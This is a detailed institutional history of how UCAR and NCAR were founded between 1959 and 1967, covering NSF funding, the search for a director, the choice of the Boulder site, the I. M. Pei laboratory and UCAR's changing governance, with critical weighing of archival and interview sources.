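At the Tucson meeting on April 2, 1959, UCAR's trustees agreed to hire a full-time director as soon as possible after July 1, if NSF had the money by then. They did not choose one until April 1960, and NSF did not sign a contract until that June. In the meantime, their planned 550-person laboratory nearly became a small office that coordinated research done elsewhere.

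### The fight over $500,000

NSF had asked Congress for $500,000 to start the institute. The Blue Book put the first year's cost at $1.16 million, but NSF had prepared its budget months earlier. In mid-May the House Appropriations Committee deleted the item.

More than $500,000 was at stake. According to Hallgren, NSF officials had said they could add money from other parts of their budget if Congress passed the item, but not if Congress deleted it. Henry Houghton, now UCAR's chairman, asked all the trustees to lobby the Senate Appropriations Committee to restore the item, and then the joint committee that would reconcile the two houses' bills. The 13 member universities were in 12 states, so they could approach 24 senators as constituents.

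Houghton testified before a Senate subcommittee on June 5, and the Senate restored the item by the end of the month. The joint committee agreed by the end of the summer, and the whole bill received final approval in mid-September. Hallgren does not record why the House committee cut the item or what changed its members' minds. The lobbying or the Academy's endorsement in July may have persuaded them. Earl Droessler, who ran NSF's atmospheric sciences program, gave some of the credit to other agencies. He recalled that the Defense, Commerce and Agriculture Departments had all supported the new center in the American Meteorological Society's *Interview with Fred White* (1994), in which he and White, a former NSF colleague, questioned each other. Droessler thought such agreement was rare, and White remembered the agencies of earlier years as jealous of one another.

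### The National Science Board's smaller plan

The National Science Board took up the plan in early September, shortly before Congress finished with the budget. The plan had well-placed supporters. Detlev Bronk, the Board's chairman, was also president of the Academy and in that role had appointed the committee that first proposed the institute. Paul Klopsteg, a member of that committee, presented the plan to the Board at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Droessler remembered that NSF's director, Alan Waterman, supported it, and that Randal Robertson, who headed the division that would oversee the institute, found the idea exciting.

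Even so, the Board approved much less than UCAR had asked for. It authorized NSF to pay UCAR up to $500,000 to establish a small scientific staff to plan research programs and facilities, and promised to make every effort to cover the group's expenses until 1965. The group would also stimulate and coordinate research and manage facilities. The Board did not envision a central research institute, or even facilities in one place. Under such a plan, one university could have housed the aircraft and another the computer, with UCAR's staff arranging who used them.

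Board members had reservations about building a central facility when all the effort could go into expanding research at the universities. Hallgren reports this from the minutes of UCAR's executive committee, whose members had heard it from NSF, so this account of the Board's reasoning is second-hand and probably incomplete.

The objection was serious. The 17 main universities had estimated that they needed about $3.9 million a year more than they were getting, which was less than a third of what the institute would cost to operate in 1965. The Board could reasonably have asked why NSF should not meet the universities' needs first. UCAR answered that grants to separate departments would not produce research on the scale of the atmosphere, but nobody had tested this by giving the departments larger and steadier grants.

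John Calhoun, a vice chancellor at Texas A&M who represented it in UCAR, later gave a different argument for a central laboratory. In NCAR's *Interview of Dr. John C. Calhoun* (1988), he said a research program, however good, can always be parceled out to many places, whereas a laboratory is tangible and somebody has to keep it going. In the 1960s Texas A&M belonged to ten or twelve university consortia. Calhoun ran one of them, which studied the Gulf of Mexico, and thought it had made a fundamental mistake by not building a facility for its members to rally around. He also believed there were only two or three years in which the government would have paid for a center like NCAR.

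Calhoun's experience with consortia gives his view weight, although he later chaired UCAR's trustees and had reason to be pleased with its choice. But his argument is mostly about how a consortium survives. A laboratory that is hard to break up is also hard to close if the money would do more good elsewhere, and the Board had to consider that possibility.

Droessler remembered the Board's decision as an unqualified success. He said the members voted in favor after a very fine speech by Klopsteg and asked for a larger NSF budget so that the work could begin. Neither he nor White had been at the meeting, and they were discussing it 35 years later. The Board did vote to go ahead with UCAR, so Droessler may have remembered the vote and forgotten its limits. The minutes that Hallgren used are better evidence of what the Board had approved, because they date from October 1959, when the trustees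 were deciding how to respond to those limits.

### A new proposal and a new name

Houghton, Thomas Malone and Werner Baum of Florida State went to NSF to discuss what the decision meant. They concluded that the Blue Book's schedule would have to change. Instead of spending the first stage only planning the full institute, a small group of scientists would also have to begin research, in temporary quarters. This set back the building program but helped UCAR, because the group would already be working together as a small laboratory.

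The trustees generally felt that nothing basic had changed and that they could still get what they wanted by acting aggressively. They decided to send NSF a new proposal, closer to the Board's wishes, that kept the plans for a center but put more emphasis on a research program and less on large facilities. UCAR's lawyer reviewed the draft, Robertson looked it over informally, and UCAR submitted it on November 16, 1959.

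The new proposal kept the center but played down the shared equipment, which had been the better-supported part of the case for an institute. This was a sensible way to start, because scientists cost less than airplanes and can begin sooner, but the proposal did not answer the Board's question of why the scientists should not work at universities.

UCAR's *A center is born* (2010) gives a gentler account of the change, in which Horace Byers of Chicago and his colleagues persisted despite skepticism and refined their idea from an early emphasis on technology to a mix of facilities and research. They may well have come to prefer the mix, but Hallgren's chronology leaves little doubt that they rewrote the proposal when they did because of the Board.

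At Cornell in October 1959, the executive committee also changed the proposed center's name from "National Institute for Atmospheric Research" to "University Center for Atmospheric Research" to make the idea more acceptable to the Board and NSF. The November proposal used the new name, which suited the Board's preference for supporting universities but gave the center the same initials as the corporation that would run it.

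UCAR kept the word "Center" but changed the rest of the name again. By November 4, 1960, when it issued a report on possible sites, it was using "National Center for Atmospheric Research". Hallgren does not explain when or why UCAR made this second change. NSF had signed the contract by then, so UCAR had less need to reassure it. In the American Meteorological Society's *Interview of Walter Orr Roberts* (1987), interviewer Ed Wolff recalled that Paul Scherer, an early NSF official, had once said that "University Center" would have been better. Roberts, NCAR's first director, disagreed. He said that the corporation already had "University" in its name and that "National" showed the center was looking after the interests of the whole country.

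### Van Allen and the other candidates

The trustees wanted a scientist who could also administer, since the director would do much to shape the institute. In Tucson they elected a nominating committee of Byers, Theodore Wright of Cornell and Richard Kassander of Arizona, and in mid-April Byers wrote to all the trustees for suggestions. James Van Allen, a University of Iowa physicist who had discovered the earth's radiation belts the year before, generally came first in their replies. Byers approached him informally and told the executive committee in August that Van Allen seemed interested.

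Several people running the search were on the list of candidates themselves, so the executive committee gave the decision to a special group that excluded Houghton, Byers, Kassander and Malone. This group also chose Van Allen. The full board of trustees approved the choice in October and authorized Houghton to negotiate. Van Allen asked to withdraw on November 6 and refused to reconsider when UCAR pressed him later that month.

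Droessler recalled that Van Allen was happy at Iowa, where he was building a group of faculty and students and had plenty of federal money for it. Van Allen had shown interest in August, before the National Science Board cut back the plan. The prospect of running a much smaller operation may also have put him off, though Droessler did not mention that as a reason.

The search started again on January 5, 1960. The members of the nominating committee who had been proposed for the job withdrew as candidates, the special group dissolved, and the nominating committee took over. In August the executive committee had approved a different plan, under which Kassander and P. Stewart Macaulay of Johns Hopkins would join the special group and help it find somebody else if Van Allen declined. Macaulay, who had had reservations about the corporation from the beginning, let Houghton know that he was displeased.

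The committee settled on four candidates. Byers was to approach two physicists, Michael Ference of the Ford Motor Company and Herbert Friedman of the Naval Research Laboratory. Houghton would speak to Malone, and Kassander to Walter Orr Roberts. By March, Ference and Malone had both said they would not take the job. Droessler recalled that Malone told Waterman he had made a commitment to the Travelers Insurance Companies and could not give it up with integrity. Friedman, whom Byers had approached only tentatively, seemed moderately interested, and Roberts definitely wanted the job.

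Hallgren worked from the minutes and letters of the time, which put Van Allen before Malone. Droessler remembered Malone turning down the job before anyone asked Van Allen, but his memory for the details of the search was not very reliable. In 1994 he said Kassander had headed the search committee, although he had correctly named Byers when he interviewed Calhoun for NCAR in 1988.

### The unease about Roberts

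Roberts was a solar astronomer who directed the High Altitude Observatory in Colorado. He told the historian DeVorkin (1983), in *Interview with Walter Orr Roberts*, that an interest in drought had led him to meteorology. A farmer's son, he had driven west through Nebraska in 1940 and seen the dead trees and abandoned farmhouses of the Dust Bowl. He came to think that the most important use of solar research might be predicting how changes in the sun affect the weather. Some scientists suspected that droughts followed a 22-year solar cycle. Roberts realized that he would not live through enough cycles to test this, so he looked for effects lasting days or weeks, which would give him thousands of cases. He set out to learn meteorology properly during a year at Harvard in 1947 and 1948.

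He already had close ties to both sides of the negotiation. The trustees had elected him to their board in Tucson as a member not representing any university. He resigned in September 1959 because he was about to become chairman of NSF's advisory panel on the atmospheric sciences, and thought he could do more for the center there without a formal connection to UCAR. By the second half of February he was in serious talks with Kassander about running the center. This would look like a conflict of interest today, but it was fairly typical of a small field in which Klopsteg had helped write the Academy's proposal and then presented the resulting plan to the National Science Board.

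On March 17, 1960, the executive committee discussed Kassander's report on these talks. It concluded that some of Roberts's views were incompatible with UCAR's philosophy but he was still the best prospect. It told the nominating committee to meet him and find out "whether his philosophy and viewpoints can be altered".

Hallgren does not list the views that worried the trustees. In the 1987 American Meteorological Society interview, Roberts said that his early ambitions for the center had been modest. He had thought that its ideal home would be a building remodeled from some other use, and that its annual budget might eventually reach $6 million, which seemed to him awfully big. Droessler kept telling him to think bigger. The Blue Book had planned an expensive new building and an operating budget more than twice as large. If Roberts described such modest plans to Kassander in February, the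 trustees may have feared that he would be content with something close to the Board's smaller plan, though they may have objected to something else.

Houghton, Byers and Kassander had a long discussion with Roberts on March 29. They basically agreed that the center should be a substantial laboratory where permanent scientists did their own research, rather than just a convenience for the universities, and that university research should be encouraged. Roberts said he wanted to stay in Boulder and wanted UCAR to absorb his observatory.

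Hallgren's summary of Byers's report on the meeting does not mention Roberts giving up any of his views. Either the executive committee had misjudged him or he accepted the trustees' position during the conversation. In any case, UCAR now had a candidate committed to the central laboratory that the Board had declined to approve six months earlier.

The executive committee accepted the report, and Roberts appeared before the full board of trustees on April 26 to present his views and answer questions. The trustees voted unanimously to offer him the job. According to UCAR's *Walter Orr Roberts' vision for the National Center for Atmospheric Research, 1961*, he directed NCAR until 1968 and was president of UCAR from 1960 to 1973.

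Calhoun thought that Byers had played a big part in recruiting Roberts, and recalled Byers remarking on an airplane that Roberts "could be had for this job". Droessler said that he had spent at least two hours pressing Roberts to take the job at a banquet in New York, where a business group was learning about the planned center. His description fits the Board of Trade dinner of October 1958. If so, Droessler was recruiting Roberts before UCAR existed and about a year before the trustees settled on Van Allen.

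Robertson, too, wanted more than a coordinating office. Roberts remembered spending much of an afternoon with him on the empty mesa where NCAR would later build its laboratory, working out three goals for the center. First of all, it should do good science, with resident scientists and visitors. It should also work with universities and government agencies to plan how to attack the biggest problems in the field, and it should provide facilities too large or complex for a single university. In September 1959 the Board had approved a staff mainly for planning and had not foreseen a resident research institute.

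### The contract

NSF and UCAR were negotiating the contract while the trustees were still deciding about Roberts. NSF presented a rough draft at the same executive committee meeting on March 17. The trustees complained that it appeared to make UCAR an adviser instead of the manager. The Board's decision could naturally be read that way, since a small planning staff mostly gives advice. But NSF could not legally run a laboratory itself, so if UCAR only advised, it was unclear who would run it.

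NSF's representatives replied that the draft would go through many more versions and that UCAR could suggest changes. By the April meeting NSF had removed most of the points the trustees disliked. The executive committee reviewed the new draft in detail and wrote a six-page list of remaining points, in order of importance, for its negotiators to raise. Someone also suggested comparing the draft with the contracts of similar organizations.

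Houghton, Macaulay, UCAR's secretary-treasurer Michael Farrell, and its lawyer Roy Wilkinson went over the final points with NSF on June 9, 1960. The two sides signed the contract at a last meeting on June 20, and UCAR's executive committee approved it on July 18.

They had agreed on every major point except the hold-harmless and patents clauses. In a hold-harmless clause, one party promises to protect the other against claims arising from the work, such as a lawsuit after an accident. This mattered to a corporation that planned to fly airplanes into storms and had little money of its own. The patents clause dealt with the rights to anything the staff invented. They might well invent something, since the Blue Book had made better measuring instruments a major aim. Hallgren does not say what each side wanted.

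The contract gave UCAR a laboratory to manage, but NSF had not promised to pay for the one described in the Blue Book. Funding was slow even on the smaller scale. In early 1961 UCAR planned to ask for another $450,000 for the current fiscal year. NSF suggested transferring $500,000 instead, because it still had that much set aside for NCAR from fiscal year 1960. This was very probably the money that Houghton and the trustees had spent the summer of 1959 trying to save.

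## Why Boulder

When NSF and UCAR signed their contract in June 1960, the center had a director but no site. The trustees had started the search a year earlier by drawing up criteria and comparing regions of the country. In October 1960, they chose a mesa outside Boulder, Colorado, that Walter Orr Roberts could see from his living room window (Warner 1985, *The National Center for Atmospheric Research*).

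### Four regions

At their first organizing meeting, in July 1958, the universities agreed to send Henry Houghton objective criteria for a site but not to suggest specific places yet. This was sensible because each of the 14 institutions might otherwise have proposed its own town. In May 1959 Houghton appointed a three-member Site Committee, chaired by Werner Baum of Florida State, to define the criteria and recommend at least two areas.

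The committee reported in October 1959. It had looked for areas that were easy to reach, had a variety of weather, suited scientists culturally and intellectually, and offered generally satisfactory living conditions. Hallgren lists the four it recommended:

- The high plains, between Cheyenne in Wyoming, North Platte in Nebraska, Amarillo in Texas and Albuquerque in New Mexico. This was mainly eastern Colorado and northeastern New Mexico.
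- The Midwest, between Minneapolis, Buffalo and Knoxville, Tennessee.
- Most of New York State, between New York City, Buffalo and Burlington, Vermont.
- Most of North Carolina and some of Virginia, between Chattanooga, Richmond and Wilmington.

These areas cover all or part of more than a dozen states, so the criteria had not narrowed the choice much. Hallgren mentions no ranking. The committee asked the trustees to shorten the list and would then look for a specific place in one of the remaining areas.

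The trustees accepted the report but, on Baum's advice, took no further action on it. Under the National Science Board's smaller plan, UCAR no longer needed land urgently. Baum also thought it better to wait for a director, which was reasonable, since the director would have to live near the site and persuade other scientists to move there. But waiting also meant that a candidate with strong views about where to live could decide the location before the committee met again.

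### Roberts's terms

Roberts had hoped from the start to bring the institute to Colorado. In May 1958, before UCAR existed, he told the trustees of his High Altitude Observatory that the new institute might be in the state and that the observatory might want to join it.

The sources differ on how firmly Roberts insisted in 1960 on staying in Boulder and having UCAR absorb the observatory. Hallgren calls this a wish, and reports that in May Roberts told the observatory's trustees the job would be highly attractive on those terms. *Walter Orr Roberts*, a UCAR archive exhibit, describes them as two conditions for accepting it. Whether they were wishes or conditions probably made little difference, because UCAR had no other candidate who definitely wanted the job. According to 1960 minutes summarized in the exhibit, the executive committee agreed that Boulder was a sound choice. The town was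 conveniently located and had a growing scientific community, including the University of Colorado and a radio laboratory of the National Bureau of Standards.

UCAR revived the Site Committee in July 1960 and told it to look at sites in the Boulder area. Baum visited in August, talked to Roberts and hired a Denver engineering firm, Ken R. White, to study several sites. A local architect, Tician Papachristou, judged how suitable the sites were for building. A Boulder physicist, Joseph Rush, considered whether they would suit the equipment for probing the air with radio waves and light. The consultants had to compare the sites with one another and, above all, with the criteria UCAR had already adopted.

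They clearly preferred Table Mountain, now usually called Table Mesa, and found that it met a high proportion of the criteria. The full committee inspected the sites in October and agreed unanimously. The executive committee voted for Table Mountain on October 10 and the trustees on October 11, also unanimously.

### Was the comparison fair?

The best evidence in UCAR's favor is that the committee put the high plains on its list in October 1959, the month the trustees chose James Van Allen as director. Van Allen's university, in Iowa City, is outside all four areas, so the committee does not seem to have drawn them to please a future director. Roberts had been a trustee until that September and could have recommended Colorado, but Hallgren does not record that he did. A straight line from Cheyenne to Albuquerque passes a few miles east of Boulder, which puts the town at the very edge of the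 area, but the areas were drawn so roughly that this hardly matters.

Boulder also did well on the criteria. Warner mentions its central location, its research environment and the chance to study storms and mountain air currents. Another advantage, which the criteria did not cover, was that none of UCAR's members was in Colorado in 1960, so the center would not be near any of the universities that controlled it.

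Nobody compared Boulder with a town in any of the other three regions. The consultants found that Table Mountain met most of the criteria, but a site in Ohio or North Carolina might have met at least as many. Boulder was weakest on access. Nine of the 14 member universities were east of the Mississippi and none was within 500 miles of Boulder, a drawback for a center that expected regular visits from professors and students.

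Two of the three consultants also had ties to Roberts. His observatory had made Rush an honorary research associate in 1955. Papachristou, an architect, told Warner that he was visiting Roberts at home one day when they wondered who owned the hillside and immediately hiked up it. He called the mesa top "a sacred site the ancient Greeks would have envied". Warner does not date the walk, but it suggests that Papachristou was more an enthusiast for the site than a neutral judge of it.

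*Table Mountain* (Physics Today, January 1961) gave the official explanation that the site was the best available for studying a large variety of atmospheric conditions. The comparison did not support so strong a claim. A critic who reviewed the finished building for Architectural Record thought that the center could have gone in a great number of places and that UCAR had really chosen the site for its spectacular beauty. The beauty of the site probably explains the choice of mesa better than the choice of town. Harald, a Boulder economic development consultant, writes that Roberts's appointment all but ensured the choice of Boulder, and Warner says that it tipped the scales.

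The committee had therefore compared sites around Boulder reasonably well, but had not compared Boulder with anywhere else. The trustees had in effect accepted the town to get the director, which the official explanation left out. Their choice was defensible, since Boulder met their criteria and they had tried for a year to hire someone else without success.

The radio laboratory that helped to recommend Boulder had arrived in a similar way. In 1949 the Bureau of Standards wanted to move it out of Washington, and narrowed a list of 28 university towns to Palo Alto, Charlottesville and Boulder. Bassi (2017), in *How did a scientific Siberia turn into AstroBoulder?*, quotes Alan Shapley, the selection committee's unofficial secretary, as admitting years later that "our minds were already made up" before the members reached Boulder. Boulder was the only finalist to make a formal offer of suitable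 land, and its Chamber of Commerce then raised about $70,000 from residents to buy it. Roberts had been the link between the Chamber and the selection committee. By 1960 he was recommending a town whose scientific community he had helped to create, and whose residents had seen that a gift of land could help attract a laboratory.

### The High Altitude Observatory

Roberts's other condition concerned the observatory, which began in 1940 as a Harvard outpost at Climax, a mining settlement 11,520 feet up in the Rockies. Roberts, then a graduate student, took a coronagraph there, the first in the western hemisphere. A coronagraph is a telescope with a disk that blocks the face of the sun, so astronomers can see its faint outer atmosphere, the corona, without waiting for an eclipse. It needs very clear, thin air, because ordinary air scatters enough sunlight to hide the corona.

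Changes in the sun's corona gave warning of disturbances in long-range radio, which made the work useful to the military. During World War II, Roberts sent coded daily reports to Washington. In 1946 Harvard and the University of Colorado set up a nonprofit company to run the observatory, and each named three of its six trustees. Roberts moved its headquarters to Boulder the next year.

Harvard withdrew in 1954 because it felt it could give no more financial help and its new administration was closing many off-campus activities. There had also been a quarrel over who ran the observatory. Donald Menzel, the Harvard astronomer who had founded the Climax station, wanted a scientific committee to approve research proposals before they went to government agencies. Roberts complained that the committee met only in Cambridge and that Menzel in practice made its decisions.

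The University of Colorado took over as the observatory's sole sponsor. By 1961 the observatory had a staff of 58, about 14 of them scientists with doctorates, and a new building on the university's campus. UCAR's trustees saw that a merger would immediately give the center a working research program. But that program would be mostly about the sun, and the universities had planned the center mainly to study the atmosphere. Some of the observatory's staff, in turn, worried that a weather center would neglect their astronomy. The promise that the observatory would remain a separate division reassured most of them.

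### A merger in reverse

The obvious procedure was for UCAR to take over the observatory's company. John Hart, a lawyer and observatory trustee who also advised UCAR in Colorado, proposed the opposite in April 1961:

1. The observatory's trustees would rewrite their company's charter and bylaws to match UCAR's, and rename the company UCAR.
2. The original UCAR, in Delaware, would transfer everything it had to the renamed company, including the NSF contract.
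3. The Delaware company would then dissolve.

Moving UCAR into the observatory's corporation was easier than the reverse because the observatory had more to transfer. It held contracts with several organizations, all of which would have had to approve a change, while UCAR needed permission only from NSF. The observatory had also received gifts that its trustees might have had no right to give to another company. It was already tax-exempt, which UCAR was not yet, and it was incorporated in Colorado, which fit UCAR's longstanding plan to reincorporate in whichever state got the center.

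The University of Colorado had to give up its right to nominate the observatory's trustees. According to its president, Quigg Newton, the university's regents regretted the loss but thought the state would gain more than the university lost.

The observatory's trustees changed its name and bylaws on November 17, 1961. UCAR's members approved the transfer on December 13, and it took effect on December 31. The UCAR that has managed NCAR since then is therefore legally the company that Harvard and Colorado founded in 1946 to observe the sun.

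### Water for the mesa

The mesa site was 565 acres of range land in five privately owned parcels. A contributor to the local website Boulder Blue Line recalls that in 1956 someone in real estate was already eager to cover it with expensive houses.

Boulder's voters had stopped such plans in July 1959, when they amended the city charter to bar the city from supplying water above 5,750 feet, about 320 feet higher than the town's base elevation. They wanted to prevent building on the foothills. The amendment passed by 2,735 votes to 852, according to the Boulder Blue Line website, and the limit became known as the Blue Line. It may well have kept the mesa empty for NCAR, but it also left NCAR without city water, because the building site was above the line.

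NCAR could in theory have found water elsewhere, but its supporters asked voters for an exception. NCAR officials promised to keep the area as a natural preserve and to construct a building that suited its surroundings. UCAR's *Preserving the Natural Landscape* notes that they and NSF also guaranteed public access, a concern among residents. Conservationists, the Chamber of Commerce and the League of Women Voters all supported the exception.

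The city voted on January 31, 1961. *Night letter from Mary Andrews, Dr. Roberts' assistant, to Dr. Henry Houghton* (1961) reported the result that night as "4-1". Andrews was rounding up slightly, since Warner puts the margin at more than three and a half to one. That is still a slightly larger share than the 76% who had voted for the Blue Line itself eighteen months before, so many residents must have supported both. They had wanted to keep houses off the foothills, and a single laboratory in a nature preserve would do that permanently.

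Boulder Reporting Lab's *A 1961 Boulder rule could cut water to NCAR's Mesa Lab* (2026) quotes the amendment that made the exception, which allows city water only while the land is "used to carry out the purposes and functions of" UCAR, NCAR or NSF. The condition became newsworthy again in early 2026, when NSF invited proposals for new ownership of the laboratory.

### Who would own the land

Colorado governor Stephen McNichols wrote to NSF about the site on October 7, 1960, three days before UCAR's executive committee voted on it. The state had promised to provide the land once UCAR made its choice. In March 1961 the legislature voted $250,000 for the land, or about $440 an acre. The purchase seems to have taken longer. Denver Public Library's newspaper index card *National center for atmospheric research* lists a report on it from November 1.

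UCAR's trustees wanted the corporation to own the site, but NSF insisted on being the sole owner. Its officials told Roberts and Houghton that they would find it prohibitively difficult to get money for the center, especially for construction, if the government did not own the land. As a concession, they said NSF could grant UCAR part of the site if UCAR showed a real need, such as a private donor wanting to pay for a building. They also gave assurances that no other government agency could take over or use the land.

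NSF got the title to the land, but Colorado attached a reverter clause. As Hallgren describes it, the land would go back to the state if anyone used it for purposes other than atmospheric research by UCAR and NCAR. This gave UCAR some of the security it had wanted from ownership because, unlike at Brookhaven, the government might lose the site if it replaced UCAR as the manager.

The state's condition on the land was stricter than the city's condition on the water. NSF might have lost the land, though not the water, if it had used the mesa for another kind of science.

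### The laboratory

Seven of UCAR's member universities had schools of architecture, and Houghton suggested asking their deans for advice. The deans met in Boulder in May 1961 and picked six firms. Roberts and his staff investigated all six and recommended I. M. Pei, whom the deans endorsed unanimously in July. Pei was known for large urban projects in New York, Philadelphia and Denver and had never designed a building outside a city. The staff considered this an advantage because they expected him to throw himself into a new challenge. He had also built in concrete on tight budgets.

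The scientists told Pei they wanted privacy, places to meet a few colleagues, and what they called the freedom to be messy. They did not want identical offices along endless corridors. Pei gave them two clusters of towers joined by a low central section, with several routes between any two points. One cluster had piped water, gas and fume hoods for laboratory work, and the other had only offices. The library, cafeteria and meeting rooms were in the middle, as the planners of 1959 had wanted.

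Pei camped on the mesa and then toured the Southwest looking for a way to build in front of mountains without seeming to compete with them. He found it in the cliff dwellings at Mesa Verde, whose irregular windows make it hard to tell how tall the buildings are. He colored the concrete with sand ground from local stone. Windows make up only about a tenth of the wall area, partly because the sun is harsh and the wind on the mesa sometimes reaches 125 miles an hour.

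In January 1963, after a cut in NCAR's proposed budget for the following fiscal year, UCAR dropped a third tower from the first phase of construction. The tower would have added 50,000 to 60,000 square feet of working space to the 97,000 in the rest of the building. UCAR described the tower as postponed, but never built it or a planned conference center. Pei was still disappointed more than twenty years later. He told Warner that the tower would have clung to the edge of the mesa and anchored the building, and that without it the building simply sits on top.

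Five firms bid for the work in March 1964. The lowest bidder, the Martin K. Eby Construction Company of Wichita, signed a contract for $4,558,943 on June 5. Laboratory fittings, furniture and other equipment brought the total to $5,827,111, about 40% of what the Blue Book had allowed for the main building. The new building was still far grander than the remodeled one that Roberts had once thought would be enough.

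NCAR's scientists had meanwhile been working in rented space, beginning with the University of Colorado's armory in June 1961. They moved to the mesa between September 1966 and January 1967. The cuts had left no room there for the High Altitude Observatory, whose staff stayed on the university campus until 1980.

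## How the universities shared control, 1959 to 1967

UCAR's 14 universities had to run one laboratory together while competing for staff, students and research money. They settled how to share control in the bylaws they adopted in December 1958, which gave each university the same number of seats on the board. By 1962 about ten other universities wanted to join, and the trustees disagreed over whether to admit them.

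### Two trustees from each university

The head of each member university named two trustees, a scientist and an administrator, who served for as long as the head wanted. Presumably the scientist knew the field and the administrator could speak for the university, though Hallgren does not explain the pairing. Werner Baum left the board in January 1964 after moving to a university outside UCAR, but he remained UCAR's secretary, an office that did not require a seat on the board.

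The trustees could also elect up to five trustees-at-large, who represented no university and served for three years. Detlev Bronk, the president of the Academy, became one in 1961. The first bylaws barred trustees-at-large from serving two terms in a row, but that rule cannot have lasted long, because in April 1961 the board elected Thomas Malone to succeed himself.

With 14 universities, the board could have as many as 33 members. It normally met only twice a year, so it elected nine of its members to an executive committee, which met at least four times a year and acted for the board between meetings. The board's chairman was automatically on the committee too. No university could have more than one person on it, so at least four of the 14 were unrepresented at any time.

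The director was UCAR's principal executive officer and ran NCAR. He answered to the board, whose executive committee supervised him closely. In the spring of 1961, the director, Walter Orr Roberts, had to ask the committee to approve individual scientists he wanted to hire.

The choice of I. M. Pei as architect that year illustrates how the parts worked together:

1. In October 1960 the full board authorized its chairman, Henry Houghton, to appoint a planning committee. He named its three members in January.
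2. The planning committee took advice from the member universities' deans of architecture, who endorsed Roberts's recommendation of Pei on July 16, 1961.
3. The executive committee approved it two days later. It told Roberts to get NSF's agreement and negotiate a contract, and gave him three helpers: a member of the planning committee, UCAR's lawyer and one of the deans.

Hallgren records no vote by the full board on the selection of Pei. The board had started the process and left the decision to others. It did vote on the building plans in October 1962, after the planning committee had provisionally approved them. The system moved fairly quickly for one involving so many institutions, mainly because about ten people could make commitments for all of them.

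### The limit of fourteen

In October 1959 a committee led by Malone recommended limiting UCAR to 16 members for the immediate future. It argued that a limit would do no harm because universities outside UCAR could easily use whatever UCAR built. The executive committee reduced the number to 14, which left room only for Washington, whose legal problems had so far kept it out. It recommended reviewing the limit in two years.

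When UCAR began, its members were almost the only universities with doctoral programs in the atmospheric sciences, but that soon changed. In June 1962 a new committee on participation, chaired by George Benton of Johns Hopkins, counted 20 to 25 institutions interested in the field. By October the committee reported outside pressure to expand and said that about ten universities wanted to join, partly for the prestige.

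Opponents of expansion worried mostly about management. Ten more universities with two trustees each would have given the board more than 50 members. Houghton also thought the people managing the center needed to care deeply about it. He warned that universities might stop feeling a continuing responsibility if they took turns on the board. He suggested making the newcomers associate members, with a council that would elect some of the trustees-at-large. Other trustees thought outsiders misunderstood UCAR and would stop asking to join once they knew they could use NCAR without joining.

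Supporters of expansion said UCAR ought to represent its field and rally support for the field. Earl Droessler, who attended the meetings for NSF, told the trustees that UCAR would find support more easily if it included a broad range of universities active in atmospheric science. His opinion must have mattered to the trustees, since NSF was paying for the center and had to defend the cost to Congress. UCAR had already seen the value of having members in many states when it lobbied the Senate in 1959.

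The argument about access favored neither side much. If outsiders could use the facilities on equal terms, exclusion did them little practical harm, but admitting them would also have done the members little harm. Size was a stronger objection, but only to giving every new member two trustees, and Benton's committee had pointed out in its first report that UCAR could admit universities without doing that. In October 1962 the committee described one way to do it, in which an annual meeting of all the member universities would elect a board of 10 or 12 people for six-year terms. It did not recommend this or anything else, because the people on the committee still disagreed.

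Houghton's point about responsibility is harder to judge. The founders had spent years planning the center, so a newcomer's representative might well have cared less about it. But a university with no part in running NCAR had even less reason to feel responsible for it.

Despite some trustees' reservations, Benton's committee then met scientists from Minnesota, Utah, Colorado State and Nevada, four universities outside UCAR. In February 1958 the planners had decided to invite Utah's representative, Vern Hales, onto the University Committee, though Utah was not among the 14 universities represented on it that June. Benton's committee concluded that outsiders felt too strongly for UCAR to delay any longer, and that a sudden change in the management would be neither feasible nor desirable.

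### The Council of Members

In April 1963 the board adopted the committee's solution, which was to admit any university that met certain requirements. Each member, old or new, would appoint one representative to a new Council of Members, while the existing board would keep full legal responsibility for managing UCAR. The members approved the necessary changes to UCAR's charter in June, and the board approved the new bylaws in October.

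The council was to be UCAR's main body for reviewing NCAR's work. It would also consider applications for membership and nominate the trustees-at-large, whose maximum number rose to six. The board made the final decision on both, although Benton's committee had proposed that the members elect new members. A new university could therefore advise UCAR and evaluate its laboratory, but it did not get the two trustees that each of the original 14 had.

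To qualify, a university had to have a doctoral program in atmospheric science that had awarded at least two doctorates in the previous three years. This test was clear, but it excluded new departments. In April 1964, after admitting the University of Colorado, the trustees replaced it with a looser one. A university now needed a clear and continuing commitment to courses and thesis research leading to a doctorate in the atmospheric sciences or a closely related field, and evidence that its program was producing scholarly work. Applying the new test required much more judgment. Hallgren does not mention any university that failed it.

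| Date of election | New members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| April 1964 | Colorado | 15 |
| October 1964 | Alaska, Colorado State, Texas, Utah | 19 |
| April 1965 | Hawaii, Minnesota | 21 |
| April 1966 | Denver, Oklahoma | 23 |

The expansion did broaden UCAR's political base, from 14 universities in 13 states in 1960 to 23 in 19 states in 1966. It also gave UCAR three members in Colorado, where it had none when it chose the site. Two of them, the University of Colorado and the University of Denver, were within about 30 miles of the laboratory, so some members now had much easier access to NCAR than others.

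The council first met on October 12, 1964, with 15 representatives, all scientists. UCAR had advised the universities to choose someone other than their scientific trustee, which would bring new people into its affairs. But Horace Byers, who chaired the board, also chaired the council. At that first meeting, the representatives said that the arrangement was probably temporary and that they should be able to choose their own officers.

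The board agreed a year later. In March 1966 the council elected Robert Fleagle of Washington as its chairman and Richard Kassander of Arizona as vice-chairman. Kassander had succeeded Byers as chairman of the board. The chairman of each body could attend the other's meetings but not vote. At its March meeting the council also accepted a critical appraisal of NCAR's work and sent it to the board. The council was now actively reviewing NCAR, but it still could not make the trustees act on its advice.

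### The 1967 reorganization

By January 1966 Kassander was telling the executive committee that UCAR's structure was generally recognized as transitional. Some universities were unhappy that UCAR asked for their support without giving them a regular say in its management. Kassander appointed a committee to design a structure that could take in any number of members and still leave management to a group small enough to be effective.

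The committee's three members, Paul Klopsteg, Alan Waterman and William Golden, were all trustees-at-large, so none had a university's seat to lose. However, Klopsteg and Waterman had been senior NSF officials when the agency was deciding whether to fund the center.

Their plan was close to the one that Benton's committee had described in 1962. The trustees amended it in October 1966 to strengthen the members' position, by allowing the annual meeting to change the bylaws and by requiring that the university trustees come from among the members' own representatives. The main provisions were:

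- Each university would send two representatives to an annual meeting, which would elect the trustees and decide on admissions and dismissals.
- The board would have 15 trustees, 12 from member universities and three at large. They would serve for three years, and the members would elect five of them each year.
- The board would meet at least four times a year and elect its own officers. Those officers and one other trustee would form a small executive committee for business that could not wait.
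- The Council of Members would cease to exist, and all universities would belong on the same terms.

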